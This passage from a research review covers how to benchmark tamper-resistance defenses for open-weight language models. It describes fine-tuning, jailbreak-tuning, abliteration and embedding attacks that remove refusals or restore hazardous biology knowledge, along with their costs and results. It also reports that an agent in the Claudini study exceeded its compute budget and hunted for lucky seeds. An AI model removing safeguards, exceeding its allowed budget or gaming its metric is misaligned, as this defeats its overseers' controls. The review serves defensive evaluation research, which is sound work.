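If a defense has erased knowledge from a model, training on data that lacks that knowledge should not restore it. Qi and colleagues used this idea to test whether the two defenses had removed anything. They fine-tuned the RepNoise model on sets of 100 examples without any harmful questions or answers, and it largely regained its ability to answer harmful questions. Rosati and colleagues had also tried attacks of this type and reported that RepNoise could mitigate them. Qi and colleagues' runs used no more computation than the larger of the original harmful attacks, so extra computation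 does not explain the disagreement.

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the TAR model on biology text from the retain set, which it was never supposed to forget. Its accuracy on the biosecurity questions largely recovered, both with the original code and with their own. This is good evidence that much of the knowledge had only been hidden, but the text was not completely unrelated to what the model was meant to forget. Tamirisa and colleagues report that they used a language model to separate passages about cellular biology, which went into the forget set, from other biology passages. Some useful material could have been left in the retain set. When they fine-tuned the model on texts about economics, a more distant subject, its accuracy on economics questions rose by 5 points and its biosecurity score rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. However, they used a much lower learning rate than Qi and colleagues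 did, so it is unclear whether the subject or the learning rate made the difference.

### How the defenders responded

Both teams disclosed some weaknesses from the start. Rosati and colleagues wrote that higher learning rates and more data could defeat RepNoise, as could a thorough search over the training settings. They also found that it failed when the attacker used a different set of harmful questions from the one used to train the defense. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that TAR did not withstand LoRA, and Qi and colleagues confirmed this. Tamirisa's team gave the result little weight in their overall claims, however, and it had little effect on their main score, an average over 28 attacks, only two of which used LoRA.

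Tamirisa and colleagues corrected the contaminated data before the re-test appeared. On October 14, 2024, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues announced in their public code repository, *tamper-resistance* (2024), that they had trained the second checkpoint, and they asked other researchers to use it for evaluations. Qi and colleagues had by then finished testing the first checkpoint. They ran further tests on its replacement and published their results in December.

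Tamirisa and colleagues replied in an appendix to a revised version of their paper. They confirmed that TAR's resistance over 1,000 steps varied with the order of the examples, and explained the problem with the seeds. When they repeated one attack with five different orders, the loss stayed high for the first 500 steps every time, then became more variable. They also reported consistent resistance over the first 500 steps for nearly all of their other attacks. Most attacks in the first version had lasted 1,000 steps, and some had lasted 5,000. For the new results, they used 500-step attacks and repeated each with three seeds. In the published abstract, they therefore wrote "hundreds of steps" instead of thousands.

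This correction is reasonable and the narrower claim is easier to defend, but it does not settle the dispute. A tamperer has no reason to stop after 500 steps, and none of the 26 biosecurity attacks in the revised paper uses the learning-rate schedule that had worked consistently for Qi and colleagues. Tamirisa and colleagues also averaged the results over the three seeds. If two runs leave accuracy at 25% and the third raises it to 65%, the average is 38%, but the attacker has a model that scores 65%.

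Qi and colleagues acknowledge that both defenses may still make attacks harder in some cases. They examined only these two but say that the same errors might affect tests of others. In its discussion of RepNoise, the 2026 survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* repeats the concern that current evaluation methods may overestimate how well such defenses work.

### What a standard test has to fix

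Qi and colleagues end with a checklist for testers, and a leaderboard's maintainers could turn most of it into rules. The maintainers should keep some parts of the test the same for every entry, deliberately vary others, and record each defense's worst result.

The training software belongs in the first group. Maintainers should choose one widely used trainer, publish its exact version, and specify which parts of each example count toward the loss. If developers used different programs, a difference between two scores could come from the programs instead of the defenses. A shared program can still contain errors, but they would affect all entries, and many more people could find them.

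Maintainers should vary the seeds and choose new ones for each evaluation, because a fixed, public list would let a developer do deliberately what happened to TAR by accident. Maintainers should also report the most harmful run along with the spread. The number of runs is mostly limited by computation. The hypothetical suite described earlier, with ten attacks and ten combinations of settings for each, needs 300 training runs per entry with three seeds and 1,400 with 14. Maintainers could save computation by trying each combination once and repeating only the most successful ones, but they might discard a strong attack after one unlucky run.

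The suite also has to cover a range of training settings, including the learning-rate schedule. Developers often leave the schedule at its default, but TAR's result depended on it. If a developer claims resistance only within a narrower range, the leaderboard should show that range next to the score.

Varying the prompt format takes much less compute because it requires no additional training. At a minimum, maintainers can give each model the questions both as plain text and in its own chat format, and read its full answers as well as its preferred letter. They should also do this before any tampering. The first TAR checkpoint would have failed at that stage.

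Finally, the maintainers need to test each defended model on harmless tasks, including some that require whole sentences or working code, and on harmful requests outside the subject of the defense. If a method is presented as removing knowledge, they can also fine-tune the model on unrelated text. If the knowledge returns, the leaderboard should not describe the method as unlearning, even if it does well against the other attacks.

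## Setting the attacker's limits and defining success

No defense resists every attacker, since someone with enough money could ignore a released model and train a dangerous one from scratch. A claim of tamper resistance must therefore describe the attacker. Qi and colleagues compare this to the rating of burglary-resistant safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert using a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. They argue that developers should either test a defense against every kind of weight modification or specify a more limited attacker and restrict their claims to that attacker.

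A fifteen-minute limit makes sense when testing a safe, because a burglar might be caught, but someone tampering with a model works in private and can take months. They can also publish the altered model, so one success may give everyone access to it. The limits on a leaderboard are therefore more arbitrary than those on a safe test, and it is better to make them generous to the attacker.

An experiment by Hossain and colleagues shows how much the attacker's limits matter. They used Booster, a defense that trains a model so that a step of harmful fine-tuning has less effect, and tuned it against a weak attacker who could take at most 64 steps and whose training data was only 2% harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this lowered the StrongREJECT score after the weak attack from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every defended model in the experiment scored at least 0.82.

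### What the attacker may change

Most tests allow the attacker only fine-tuning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends a worst-case test that also covers steering (changing the model's internal activity while it runs), model editing, pruning, quantization (storing the parameters less precisely), distillation (training another model on its outputs), merging and backdoor insertion. A leaderboard could start with fewer attacks, but it should list the ones it omits, because Kuo and colleagues got past fine-tuning defenses without any fine-tuning.

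The rules also have to cover what an attacker does before training starts. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled some of the parameters of the *Deep Ignorance* models. This takes very little computation and leaves the model's answers unchanged, but it affects how quickly later training can alter the model. After 293 steps of fine-tuning on WMDP biology questions, the filtered model reached 58.5% accuracy on the training questions without rescaling and 69.3% with it. The unfiltered model reached 68.9% without rescaling.

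Rescaling could also slow an attack. Without rescaling, the unfiltered model needed 125 steps to reach 60% accuracy and the filtered model needed 150. A different rescaling raised the unfiltered model's count to 225. A developer could therefore raise a model's step count without removing any knowledge.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once rescaling is taken into account. Their evidence is less conclusive here than their evidence against step counts. On held-out questions, the rescaled filtered model scored 54.0%, still below the unfiltered model's 60.0%. The runs were also short and used plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning uses methods that adapt the size of each update.

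Finally, the rules should specify whether the attacker may supply documents in the prompt. None of the defenses that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer. But they point out that a person who can find such a passage may not gain much from the model.

### The limits used so far

O'Brien and colleagues compared the fine-tuning attacks in eleven papers, including their own. The attacks tried to recover biological knowledge from models with at least 1 billion parameters, and the shortest lasted 8 steps. The table shows five of the papers, including one from 2024 in which Łucki and colleagues attacked unlearning methods. For each paper, it gives the largest value of each quantity across all experiments, so the last column is an upper estimate of how many examples the model processed, counting repeats.

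| Test | Different examples | Batch size | Steps | Steps × batch size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Che and colleagues | 128 | 64 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Łucki and colleagues | 1,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Tamirisa and colleagues (TAR) | 54,258 | 128 | 500 | 64,000 |
| Qi and colleagues | 50,000 | 64 | 1,000 | 64,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 80,000 | 16 | 10,000 | 160,000 |

The figure of 500 steps for TAR matches the revised paper, not the first version.

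O'Brien and colleagues' own attack processed 305 million tokens in about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs. The team also tested attacks on the models' internal activity, and the filtered models were the most resistant in all but one of the comparisons. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly undid representation rerouting. However, the team ran the harmful fine-tuning only four times, at a single learning rate, and reported the average. Given how much small changes mattered for TAR, a search over the settings might have found a stronger attack.

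They also doubt that 10,000 steps is a high limit. The attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the models' original training, and anyone who can run 100 steps can run several thousand more at little extra cost. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

O'Brien and colleagues expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. Producing the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous dataset might require scarcer expertise. Leaderboard designers who give the attacker a ready-made dataset therefore assume that someone has already done the most expensive part of the work. Training data matters less when the attack targets refusal. When Hossain and colleagues increased the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 in an attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the best StrongREJECT scores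 rose only from about 0.63 to 0.7.

### A well-funded attacker

OpenAI considered a much stronger attacker before it released gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed that the attacker had technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialized data and a computing budget of perhaps several million dollars, but could not train a comparable model from scratch. By contrast, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with less than $200 of compute.

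Wallace and colleagues treated removing refusals and improving dangerous abilities as separate tasks. For the first, they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tried out answers to unsafe requests and was rewarded for complying. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its general abilities. For the second, they trained the model to solve biology problems using a web browser and cybersecurity challenges using a computer terminal.

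The biology training considerably improved results on many tests, partly because the model no longer refused. The model still did worse than o3, then one of OpenAI's leading closed models, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. The cybersecurity training made little difference, and neither version could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI took these results into account when it decided to release the model.

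Wallace and colleagues did not give the other open-weight models the same training, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with those. They also did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the training data. The study's reference point, o3, dates from 2025, and open-weight models have improved a great deal since then.

A leaderboard could not afford to repeat this for every entry. It can realistically simulate attackers who spend hundreds or thousands of dollars, so a good score would be weak evidence that a model resists attackers who spend millions.

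### Steps, tokens, compute or money

Steps are a poor unit because a step can process one example or more than a hundred. Tokens avoid that problem, but each token costs more on a larger model. Compute, the number of arithmetic operations, takes both into account. Processing a token requires about 2 operations per parameter, and calculating the gradients takes about twice as many again. Fine-tuning a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes roughly

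C ≈ 6 × N × D.

By this formula, O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 1.3 × 10^19 operations, while Qi and colleagues' successful attack on TAR took about 9 × 10^17. The first attack used 10 times as many steps, 2.5 times as many examples and 14 times as much compute.

The choice of unit can reverse a trend. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data of models of several sizes, then measured how much fine-tuning on medical articles each model needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, so the amount of fine-tuning in other units can be calculated from their token counts.

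| Cost of recovery after filtering | 113 million parameters | 1,030 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning tokens | 130,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of original training tokens | 0.006% | 0.0005% |
| Compute (operations) | 9 × 10^13 | 6 × 10^14 |

Attacking the larger model took slightly fewer tokens but 7 times as much compute. As a share of the original training, the attack was about one-twelfth the size. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, also found that larger models needed less fine-tuning in proportion to their original training.

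*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) recommends compute as the common unit because it does not depend on the hardware and can be converted into time, energy or money. Its experiments used prompt-based attacks, but the argument also applies to fine-tuning. However, large models look more resistant by this measure simply because they take more compute to run. With one gradient-based attack, breaking the 7-billion-parameter version of a model took 20 times as much compute as breaking the 0.5-billion-parameter version. The larger version has about 14 times as many parameters, which accounts for most of the difference.

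Dividing the compute needed for an attack by the compute needed to attack a comparable model of the same size removes this effect. Glarou and Jaggi use such a ratio to evaluate DETER, which periodically trains a model to do badly on some of the filtered documents. Recovery took 3 times as many tokens as after filtering alone for the smallest model and 20 times as many for the largest. But an attack can require little compute even when the ratio is large. The 20-fold ratio corresponds to 2.09 million tokens, or about two minutes of computing on one processor at the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' attack.

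Maintainers could therefore set a compute limit for each model size and also publish the number of steps, the number of tokens, and the ratio. They also need to test the model often during an attack. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports scores every 500 steps. The two smallest filtered models had already recovered by the first test, so the results show only that recovery took fewer than 4 × 10^16 operations.

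A limit stated in money is easier for most readers to understand and can include data and labor, but computing prices change. Whatever the unit, the total should include failed attempts. Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each fine-tuning attack, so counting only the best run would greatly understate the resources an attacker without prior knowledge would have to use. However, larger models may not require more attempts. In one of Kuo and colleagues' attacks, 20 randomly chosen settings achieved about two thirds of the full search's success rate for both 1-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models.

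### Harmfulness with ability kept

Hossain and colleagues consider an attack successful if the model complies with more harmful requests and keeps most of its general ability. When they maximized harmfulness alone, full fine-tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 59% to 18%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing. The resulting model scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT but would probably be of little use to an attacker.

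They therefore set a utility limit, the largest loss of ability at which an attack still counts. If H(a) is the model's harmfulness after attack a, U(a) its MMLU-Pro accuracy after the attack and U₀ its accuracy before, the worst-case score is

max H(a) over all attacks with U(a) ≥ 0.9 × U₀.

The attacker may reduce the model's accuracy by up to 10% of its original value, so a model that starts at 45% has to stay at or above 40.5%. The 10% limit is a matter of judgment, and it affects the results. When Hossain and colleagues allowed a loss of 20%, harmfulness scores rose further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen3 models.

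A more serious problem is that U₀ is the accuracy of the defended model. The undefended Llama 3 model scored about 45%, but the version with TAR scored 18% before any attack. An attack on the TAR model can therefore count as a success even if it leaves accuracy at 16.2%, which would disqualify an attack on the undefended model. Two other defenses, CTRL and T-Vaccine, left Llama models with 7% to 9% accuracy, which is worse than guessing, so the utility limit excludes almost no attacks on them.

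Using the undefended model's accuracy as U₀ would create the opposite problem. An attack on the TAR model would count only if it raised accuracy from 18% to at least 40.5%, so a developer could get an excellent score by ruining the model. Maintainers could avoid both problems by first requiring that a defended model keep most of the undefended model's ability, and then using the undefended model's accuracy as U₀.

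Another solution is to compare models of equal ability. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) tests SGTM, a method that concentrates unwanted knowledge in parameters that the developer can remove. The SGTM model had slightly less general knowledge than the models trained on filtered data, which might have made it seem more resistant. The paper therefore repeats the attacks on earlier checkpoints of the filtered models, chosen to match SGTM's general knowledge, and reports that SGTM remained robust.

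The utility limit is also small compared with the measurement error. Hossain and colleagues used 560 MMLU-Pro questions. At an accuracy of 45%, the standard error is

√(0.45 × 0.55 / 560) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points, while the permitted loss is 4.5 points. Even if U₀ were known exactly, a tampered model that had really lost 7 points would pass about 11% of the time, and one that had lost only 2.5 points would fail about 17% of the time. For the TAR model, the standard error is 1.6 points and the permitted loss only 1.8. Trying 40 settings makes this worse, because the search picks the most harmful model that passes, and that model may have passed by luck.

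Using about 2,500 questions would reduce the standard error at 45% to 1 percentage point. To save computation, maintainers could use the small set during the search and retest only the most harmful models on a larger one.

MMLU-Pro is also only one measure of ability. Hossain and colleagues found that when MMLU-Pro scores fell by at least 10%, scores on each of four other tests, including programming and mathematics, fell by at least that much in 79% to 89% of cases. This supports using MMLU-Pro to detect general damage, but not replacing the wider range of tests that revealed TAR's side effects.

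### Refusal and missing knowledge

If a defense works by refusal, the attacker succeeds when the model gives useful harmful answers. The success test should therefore judge the content of the answers, as StrongREJECT does, and not just count refusals. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) compares automatic ratings of harmfulness and compliance for models fine-tuned on ordinary instructions. Compliance was generally higher than harmfulness, since models often gave safe answers without refusing. For a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, harmfulness fell during training while compliance rose overall.

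If the developer has removed the knowledge or kept it out, the attacker has to teach it to the model. A natural definition of success is that the model becomes as knowledgeable as the same model without the defense. Glarou and Jaggi use this definition and measure knowledge by how well the model predicts medical articles. But their largest DETER model still did worse on medical questions than the filtered model, even after fine-tuning well beyond the point of success. A leaderboard should therefore test whether the model can answer questions, and keep those questions out of the attacker's training data. Wallace and colleagues, for example, trained gpt-oss on WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP was no longer an independent test of that model.

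WMDP also includes questions that can be answered without knowing the subject, which affects where to set the threshold. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. They removed 405 questions that three models had answered correctly from the answer choices alone, which left 868. On these, the unfiltered model scored 43.2% and the two filtered models about 34%. An attacker therefore has to gain only about 9 points to succeed, and each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

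Many developers will not have an undefended version for comparison, because training a large model twice is expensive. Maintainers could then set a fixed threshold or, as Wallace and colleagues did, compare the tampered model with other available models. This comparison would need regular updates, since a tampered model that is unusually dangerous one year may be only average the next.

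## The attacks in the suite and the search over their settings

TamperBench, a toolkit by Hossain and colleagues, is the closest existing equivalent of AutoAttack for model weights. A tester supplies a model and a list of attacks. The program runs each attack, searches for settings that make it stronger, and measures the results.

TamperBench grew out of a smaller toolkit, *SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025), which looked at 24 recent defenses and found that the developers of more than 60% of them had used a combination of datasets that nobody else used. SafeTuneBed dealt mainly with companies that fine-tune models on their customers' data. These companies can also intervene during fine-tuning or repair the model afterward, so the toolkit covered those defenses too. It ran each method with settings chosen in advance. TamperBench concentrates on defenses that a developer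 can build in before releasing the weights, and it searches for the most damaging attack settings for each model.

### Nine attacks

| Class | Attacks | What the class represents | Settings searched? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning | Full, LoRA | Openly training the model to comply with harmful requests | Yes |
| Multilingual fine-tuning | One, in French | The same, in another language | Yes |
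| Jailbreak-tuning | Backdoor, style modulation, competing objectives | Training the model to comply when a request contains certain wording | Yes |
| Benign fine-tuning | Full, LoRA | Weakening the safeguards by accident | Yes |
| Attack on internal representations | Embedding attack | Manipulating what the model calculates, without changing its weights | No |

The suite includes a multilingual attack because earlier research found that harmful fine-tuning in one language can weaken a model's refusals in all languages. The suite also includes an embedding attack. A model converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the attacker adds embeddings that correspond to no real words and adjusts them until the model complies.

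Jailbreak-tuning needs more explanation. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around a model's refusals. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-Tuning*, put jailbreak wording into harmful training examples and then used the same wording in their requests to the finished model. The three variants in TamperBench differ in the wording:

- A backdoor uses an arbitrary phrase that has nothing to do with the request.
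- Style modulation asks for a harmless style of answer.
- Competing objectives plays the model's training to be helpful against its training to refuse.

Murphy and colleagues mostly attacked closed models through the fine-tuning services of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning gave GPT-4o a StrongREJECT score of about 0.35, and adding a style instruction raised it to 0.7 or more. Competing objectives produced the highest score on nearly every model. Using a jailbreak only after ordinary harmful fine-tuning had just part of the effect, so the full effect requires the jailbreak wording during training as well. Backdoors gave no consistent advantage on the two open-weight models in the study.

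Murphy and colleagues also found that jailbreaks that worked better on unmodified models tended to work better in jailbreak-tuning, although they had few data points. If this holds, a leaderboard's maintainers could use less compute by testing new jailbreak wordings as prompts first and training with only the most effective ones.

In an early version of TamperBench, the jailbreak-tuning attacks hid a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, as an attacker must when a company screens the training data. The version for KDD, a 2026 data-mining conference, left out the harmless examples because nobody screens the data when an attacker fine-tunes a downloaded model. This change probably made the attacks stronger. When Murphy and colleagues left out the harmless examples in tests on two Gemini models, harmfulness rose by around 50 percentage points on one and 10 to 20 on the other.

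The suite's nine attacks have much in common. Eight are fine-tuning attacks, and the six harmful ones among them all use the same collection of requests and answers, translated for the French attack. RepNoise failed when the attacker used different harmful questions from those in its training, so adding a second collection might reveal more than adding another attack that uses the first.

TamperBench also has no attack that changes the weights without training. Kuo and colleagues used one called abliteration, which estimates the direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to refusal and removes it from the weights. They tried it on SEAM, a defense meant to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. The share of BeaverTails questions that drew a harmful answer rose from 2% to 73%. SEAM's mechanism depends on the attacker training the model, which abliteration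 doesn't do. The attack also takes little compute, so it is an obvious candidate for a standard suite.

### The search, step by step

For each model and each of the eight fine-tuning attacks, TamperBench goes through the following steps:

1. Optuna, a program for optimization, proposes a combination of settings such as the learning rate, the number of steps and the prompt format.
2. TamperBench trains a fresh copy of the model with those settings and measures its StrongREJECT score and its MMLU-Pro accuracy.
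3. Optuna uses the StrongREJECT score to choose the next combination, and the process repeats until there have been 40 trials.
4. TamperBench discards every trial that broke the utility limit by losing more than 10% of the model's original MMLU-Pro accuracy. The most harmful remaining trial becomes the result for that attack.

The third step uses Bayesian optimization, which keeps a statistical estimate of how the settings affect the score and updates it after every trial. It then proposes settings that look promising or whose effect is still uncertain. This usually finds good settings in fewer trials than working through a fixed grid.

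A complete evaluation of one model takes 8 × 40 = 320 training runs plus the embedding attack, so 21 models take 6,720 training runs plus the embedding attacks. Hossain and colleagues limit the computation by keeping the training data, batch size and optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into updates) the same in every trial. They tested the choice to fix the optimizer by letting the search pick among several in a LoRA attack on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and the attack did not get stronger.

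### Main results

All 21 models, including those with defenses, had worst-case scores above 0.74. The competing objectives attack was the strongest on 14 of them. The six harmful weight attacks had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84 across the models.

An experiment by Murphy and colleagues suggests why these averages are close together. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and the share of harmful data on a Llama and a Qwen model. All attacks did little with the weakest training and came near the maximum with the strongest, so large differences appeared only in between. A search for the most harmful settings moves every attack toward the strong end, so it should narrow the gaps. The weaker attacks still serve as a safeguard, as in AutoAttack, because the competing-objectives attack was not the strongest on seven models.

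Strengthening the attacks also changed which defense looked best. Triplet trains a model to represent all harmful requests in much the same way, so that it cannot answer them in detail. In an early version of the paper, Hossain and colleagues described Triplet as often the most robust defense, and it reduced a Llama model's average score under malicious attacks from 0.77 to 0.52. The KDD version used more harmful data in its ordinary harmful attacks and allowed longer training. Triplet's average in that version, reported in an appendix, was 0.70, compared with 0.76 for the undefended model. Most of Triplet's advantage disappeared, though differences in grading may account for part of the change.

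### What the search may miss

The search maximizes harmfulness and applies the utility limit only at the end. If the most harmful settings also damage the model too much to meet that limit, as they did with Qwen3-8B, the search will keep trying similar settings, and the final step will discard the results. If 30 of the 40 trials use such settings, only 10 remain for attacks that could meet the limit, and the search does not direct those 10 toward the most harmful attack within it.

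This error makes defenses look stronger than they are. It could matter most for defenses like SEAM, if harmful training damages a model's general abilities before it damages the harmful answers.

A simple remedy is to include the limit in the quantity that the program maximizes. If s is a combination of settings, H(s) the harmfulness it produces, U(s) the remaining accuracy and U₀ the original accuracy, the search could maximize

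H(s) − c × max(0, 0.9 × U₀ − U(s)),

where c sets the size of the penalty. A model within the limit keeps its full score, and one outside loses more the further it falls short, which steers later trials back. The existing design has one advantage, which is that Hossain and colleagues could use the same trials to report results for a 10% limit, a 20% limit and no limit. A penalized search would suit only the limit it was built for.

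The rules also need to cover the case where no trial satisfies the limit. The unmodified model always does, so its harmfulness is a sensible result to report for the failed attack.

There is some evidence that 40 trials are too few. Full fine-tuning can reach all the weights that LoRA can, so with the same data, a perfect search should never find LoRA stronger. In the early version, harmful LoRA did at least as well as full fine-tuning on 14 of 21 models, at similar or better accuracy. Some of these results may be ties, but the search probably missed stronger settings for full fine-tuning on several models.

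Benign fine-tuning attacks represent accidental tampering, so selecting the most harmful of 40 trials measures an exceptionally unlucky outcome for a developer. To estimate the usual risk, maintainers could instead choose the settings that work best for the benign task and then measure harmfulness.

The embedding attack has the opposite problem, because Hossain and colleagues did not search its settings. They used a configuration that had worked well for its inventors, since one run takes about seven to eight times as much compute as a fine-tuning attack. Forty trials would take as much compute as roughly 300 fine-tuning runs, nearly doubling the total needed to evaluate a model. In the early version, the attack had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This is weak evidence that these models resist attacks on their internal representations, because the attack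 was tried in only one configuration, while every competing attack had 40 attempts.

### Lucky trials

Choosing the highest of many scores introduces an error in the other direction. Suppose that 40 combinations of settings produce equally harmful models, but each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.03. The highest measured score will then exceed the true value by an average of

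2.16 × 0.03 ≈ 0.065.

The excess would be about 0.046 with 10 trials and about 0.087 with 320. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A leaderboard therefore has to use the same number of trials for every entry, or entries with more trials will look less safe for that reason alone.

The excess from the winner's curse depends on how noisy the measurements are, and the harm that the search misses depends on how a particular defense responds to training. The two therefore do not simply cancel, and their balance can differ from one entry to the next.

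If a lucky order of training examples makes a model unusually harmful, its score should count, because an attacker can keep that model. A high score caused by chance error in measurement, such as a grader overrating an ordinary model, should not count because it gives the attacker nothing. Maintainers can tell the two apart by saving the highest-scoring models from the search and testing them again on new requests.

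Kuo and colleagues did something similar with abliteration. Their full search tried 96 configurations and counted a request as answered if any of them produced a harmful answer. Because this could overstate the strength of a single attack, they also chose configurations on one set of requests and tested them on another. Against SEAM, the best configuration chosen this way got harmful answers to 58% of the BeaverTails questions, compared with 73% for the full search. Against TAR, the figures were 6% and 26%, and TAR already gave harmful answers to 5% without any attack. Almost all of the attack's success against TAR therefore came from having 96 chances at each question. To use those chances, an attacker would have to run many versions of the model and pick out the useful answers.

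The same experiment shows why maintainers should retest several configurations instead of only the best one. On another benchmark, HarmBench, the configuration that had looked best against SEAM succeeded on only 8% of the requests, while the top five together succeeded on 90%.

Murphy and colleagues dealt with the winner's curse by calculating a range of plausible ranks for each attack, adjusted so that all the ranges hold at once with 95% confidence. The competing-objectives attack was clearly the most effective on GPT-4o, but on Gemini 1.5 Flash they could conclude only that it was among the top three. A leaderboard could publish such ranges for defenses so that readers do not mistake a difference of 0.01 for a real one.

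### Two meanings of "adaptive"

A settings search adjusts an attack to each model but keeps the attack's procedure fixed, so it involves much less adaptation than the adaptive attacks Tramèr and colleagues designed. They read each defense's paper and code and formed hypotheses about why it might fail. They then wrote a new loss function, chose a method for optimizing it, and revised both after seeing the results.

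An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defense, so once it is part of a standard suite, it is a fixed attack for every later entry. Tramèr and colleagues found that researchers who proposed defenses often reused an attack that had been adaptive against an earlier defense, without considering how to change it for their own.

The weaknesses an automatic search can find depend on which settings it varies. Qi and colleagues studied failed runs, as the designer of an adaptive attack would, and found that a learning-rate schedule with a gentler start defeated TAR. But the schedule is an ordinary setting, and an automatic search could have found it without anyone understanding TAR. TamperBench's software supports a gradual start, but its search does not try one. This omission may partly explain why, in the KDD version's appendix, the TAR model averages 0.41 under malicious attacks, far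 below the undefended model's 0.76. With more settings, the search could find more such weaknesses, but its 40 trials would cover the possibilities more thinly.

AI agents may be able to automate some of the remaining work. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that wrote and tested new attack programs for finding prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It compares them with 25 existing attacks, each tuned with 100 Optuna trials. The agents beat the best of these by their sixth experiment and eventually reached a loss ten times lower, mostly by recombining and tuning known methods. *Claudini* calls the approach "an automated form of adaptive attack" and recommends it as a minimum test for new defenses.

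These experiments did not involve weight tampering, and some of the new attacks were general enough to work on models the agents had never seen. *Claudini* cites AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark that tests whether agents can design attacks for particular defenses. The best agents broke 21% of its real-world image defenses. Agents have improved since then, so they can probably break more now.

Agents would still fit poorly into a fixed suite. In *Claudini*, two independent runs against the same model ended with very different attacks. In one run, the agent ran out of real improvements and began to exceed the permitted budget and search for lucky seeds. This lowered the loss on the training example but did not help on new ones. A leaderboard could list agents' results in a separate column, as RobustBench does with outside attacks. In the automatic part of the suite, "adaptive" can only mean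 that a search chose the settings for each entry, so "searched" would be clearer.

### What an attack with nothing to tune would require

TamperBench is already parameter-free in the sense that a tester can run it without choosing any training settings. It does this by repeating each attack 40 times. Croce and Hein's Auto-PGD instead adjusts its step size during a single run, leaving the tester to choose only the number of iterations. An equivalent attack on model weights would leave only the compute budget to choose.

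Such an attack would need a reliable sign of progress. Auto-PGD checks whether the loss is rising, which takes almost no extra compute because the attack calculates the loss anyway. In fine-tuning, the loss on the training examples can keep improving while the model's other abilities deteriorate, so the attack would have to pause regularly to generate and grade answers that test both harmfulness and general ability. It could save the best permitted model so far and, when progress stalled, return to it with a lower learning rate, much as Auto-PGD returns to its best image. Even without automatic adjustment, testing several checkpoints from each run would give the search more permitted models to choose from.

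A standard suite would also need to be robust to changes that affect only the scale of the numbers, as AutoAttack is through its DLR loss. Rescaling of the kind Rosati and colleagues tried can make a fixed learning rate too low for one copy of a model but suitable for an equivalent copy.

Finally, someone would have to show that the attack's internal constants work on models they weren't chosen for. Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD, covering three step sizes, each with and without momentum (carrying over part of the previous update). With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD did better than the best of the six on 32 of 43 models. A comparable test for weight tampering would run the self-adjusting attack once on each of many defended models and compare the results with those of a 40-trial search.

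Until an attack passes such a test, people still have to choose the search ranges, and their choices can favor some defenses. Hossain and colleagues raised the maximum number of training steps for the KDD version because some models learned slowly, and a defense that works by slowing training would have benefited from the old maximum. Maintainers can check for this problem by seeing whether the best trials are at the edge of a range. If they are, a stronger attack probably exists outside that range.

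## What counts as an entry: released checkpoints, rebuilt defenses and their side effects

Maintainers can test the checkpoint that a defense's inventors released, or they can rebuild the defense from its paper and code and apply it to a model they choose. A released checkpoint's score measures how well that one model resists tampering. Testing a rebuilt defense evaluates the method, which matters more to a developer who wants to protect a different model.

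Testers sometimes have to rebuild a defense because no checkpoint was released. *SLDR* (2026), a paper about a defense against harmful fine-tuning, includes the reproducibility guidelines of NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference. For a new model, the guidelines accept either access to the model or a way to reproduce it, so a team can publish a defense without releasing a checkpoint.

Hossain and colleagues did both. Their main experiment included five released checkpoints, all made from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With Triplet, the average StrongREJECT score under malicious attacks was 0.85, the same as without a defense. (The lower averages given earlier, 0.70 and 0.76, came from a second automatic grader.) Triplet did better against benign fine-tuning, averaging 0.26 compared with 0.35 without a defense. TAR lowered the worst-case score from 0.88 to 0.76, but the model lost much of its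 general ability.

### Seven rebuilt defenses

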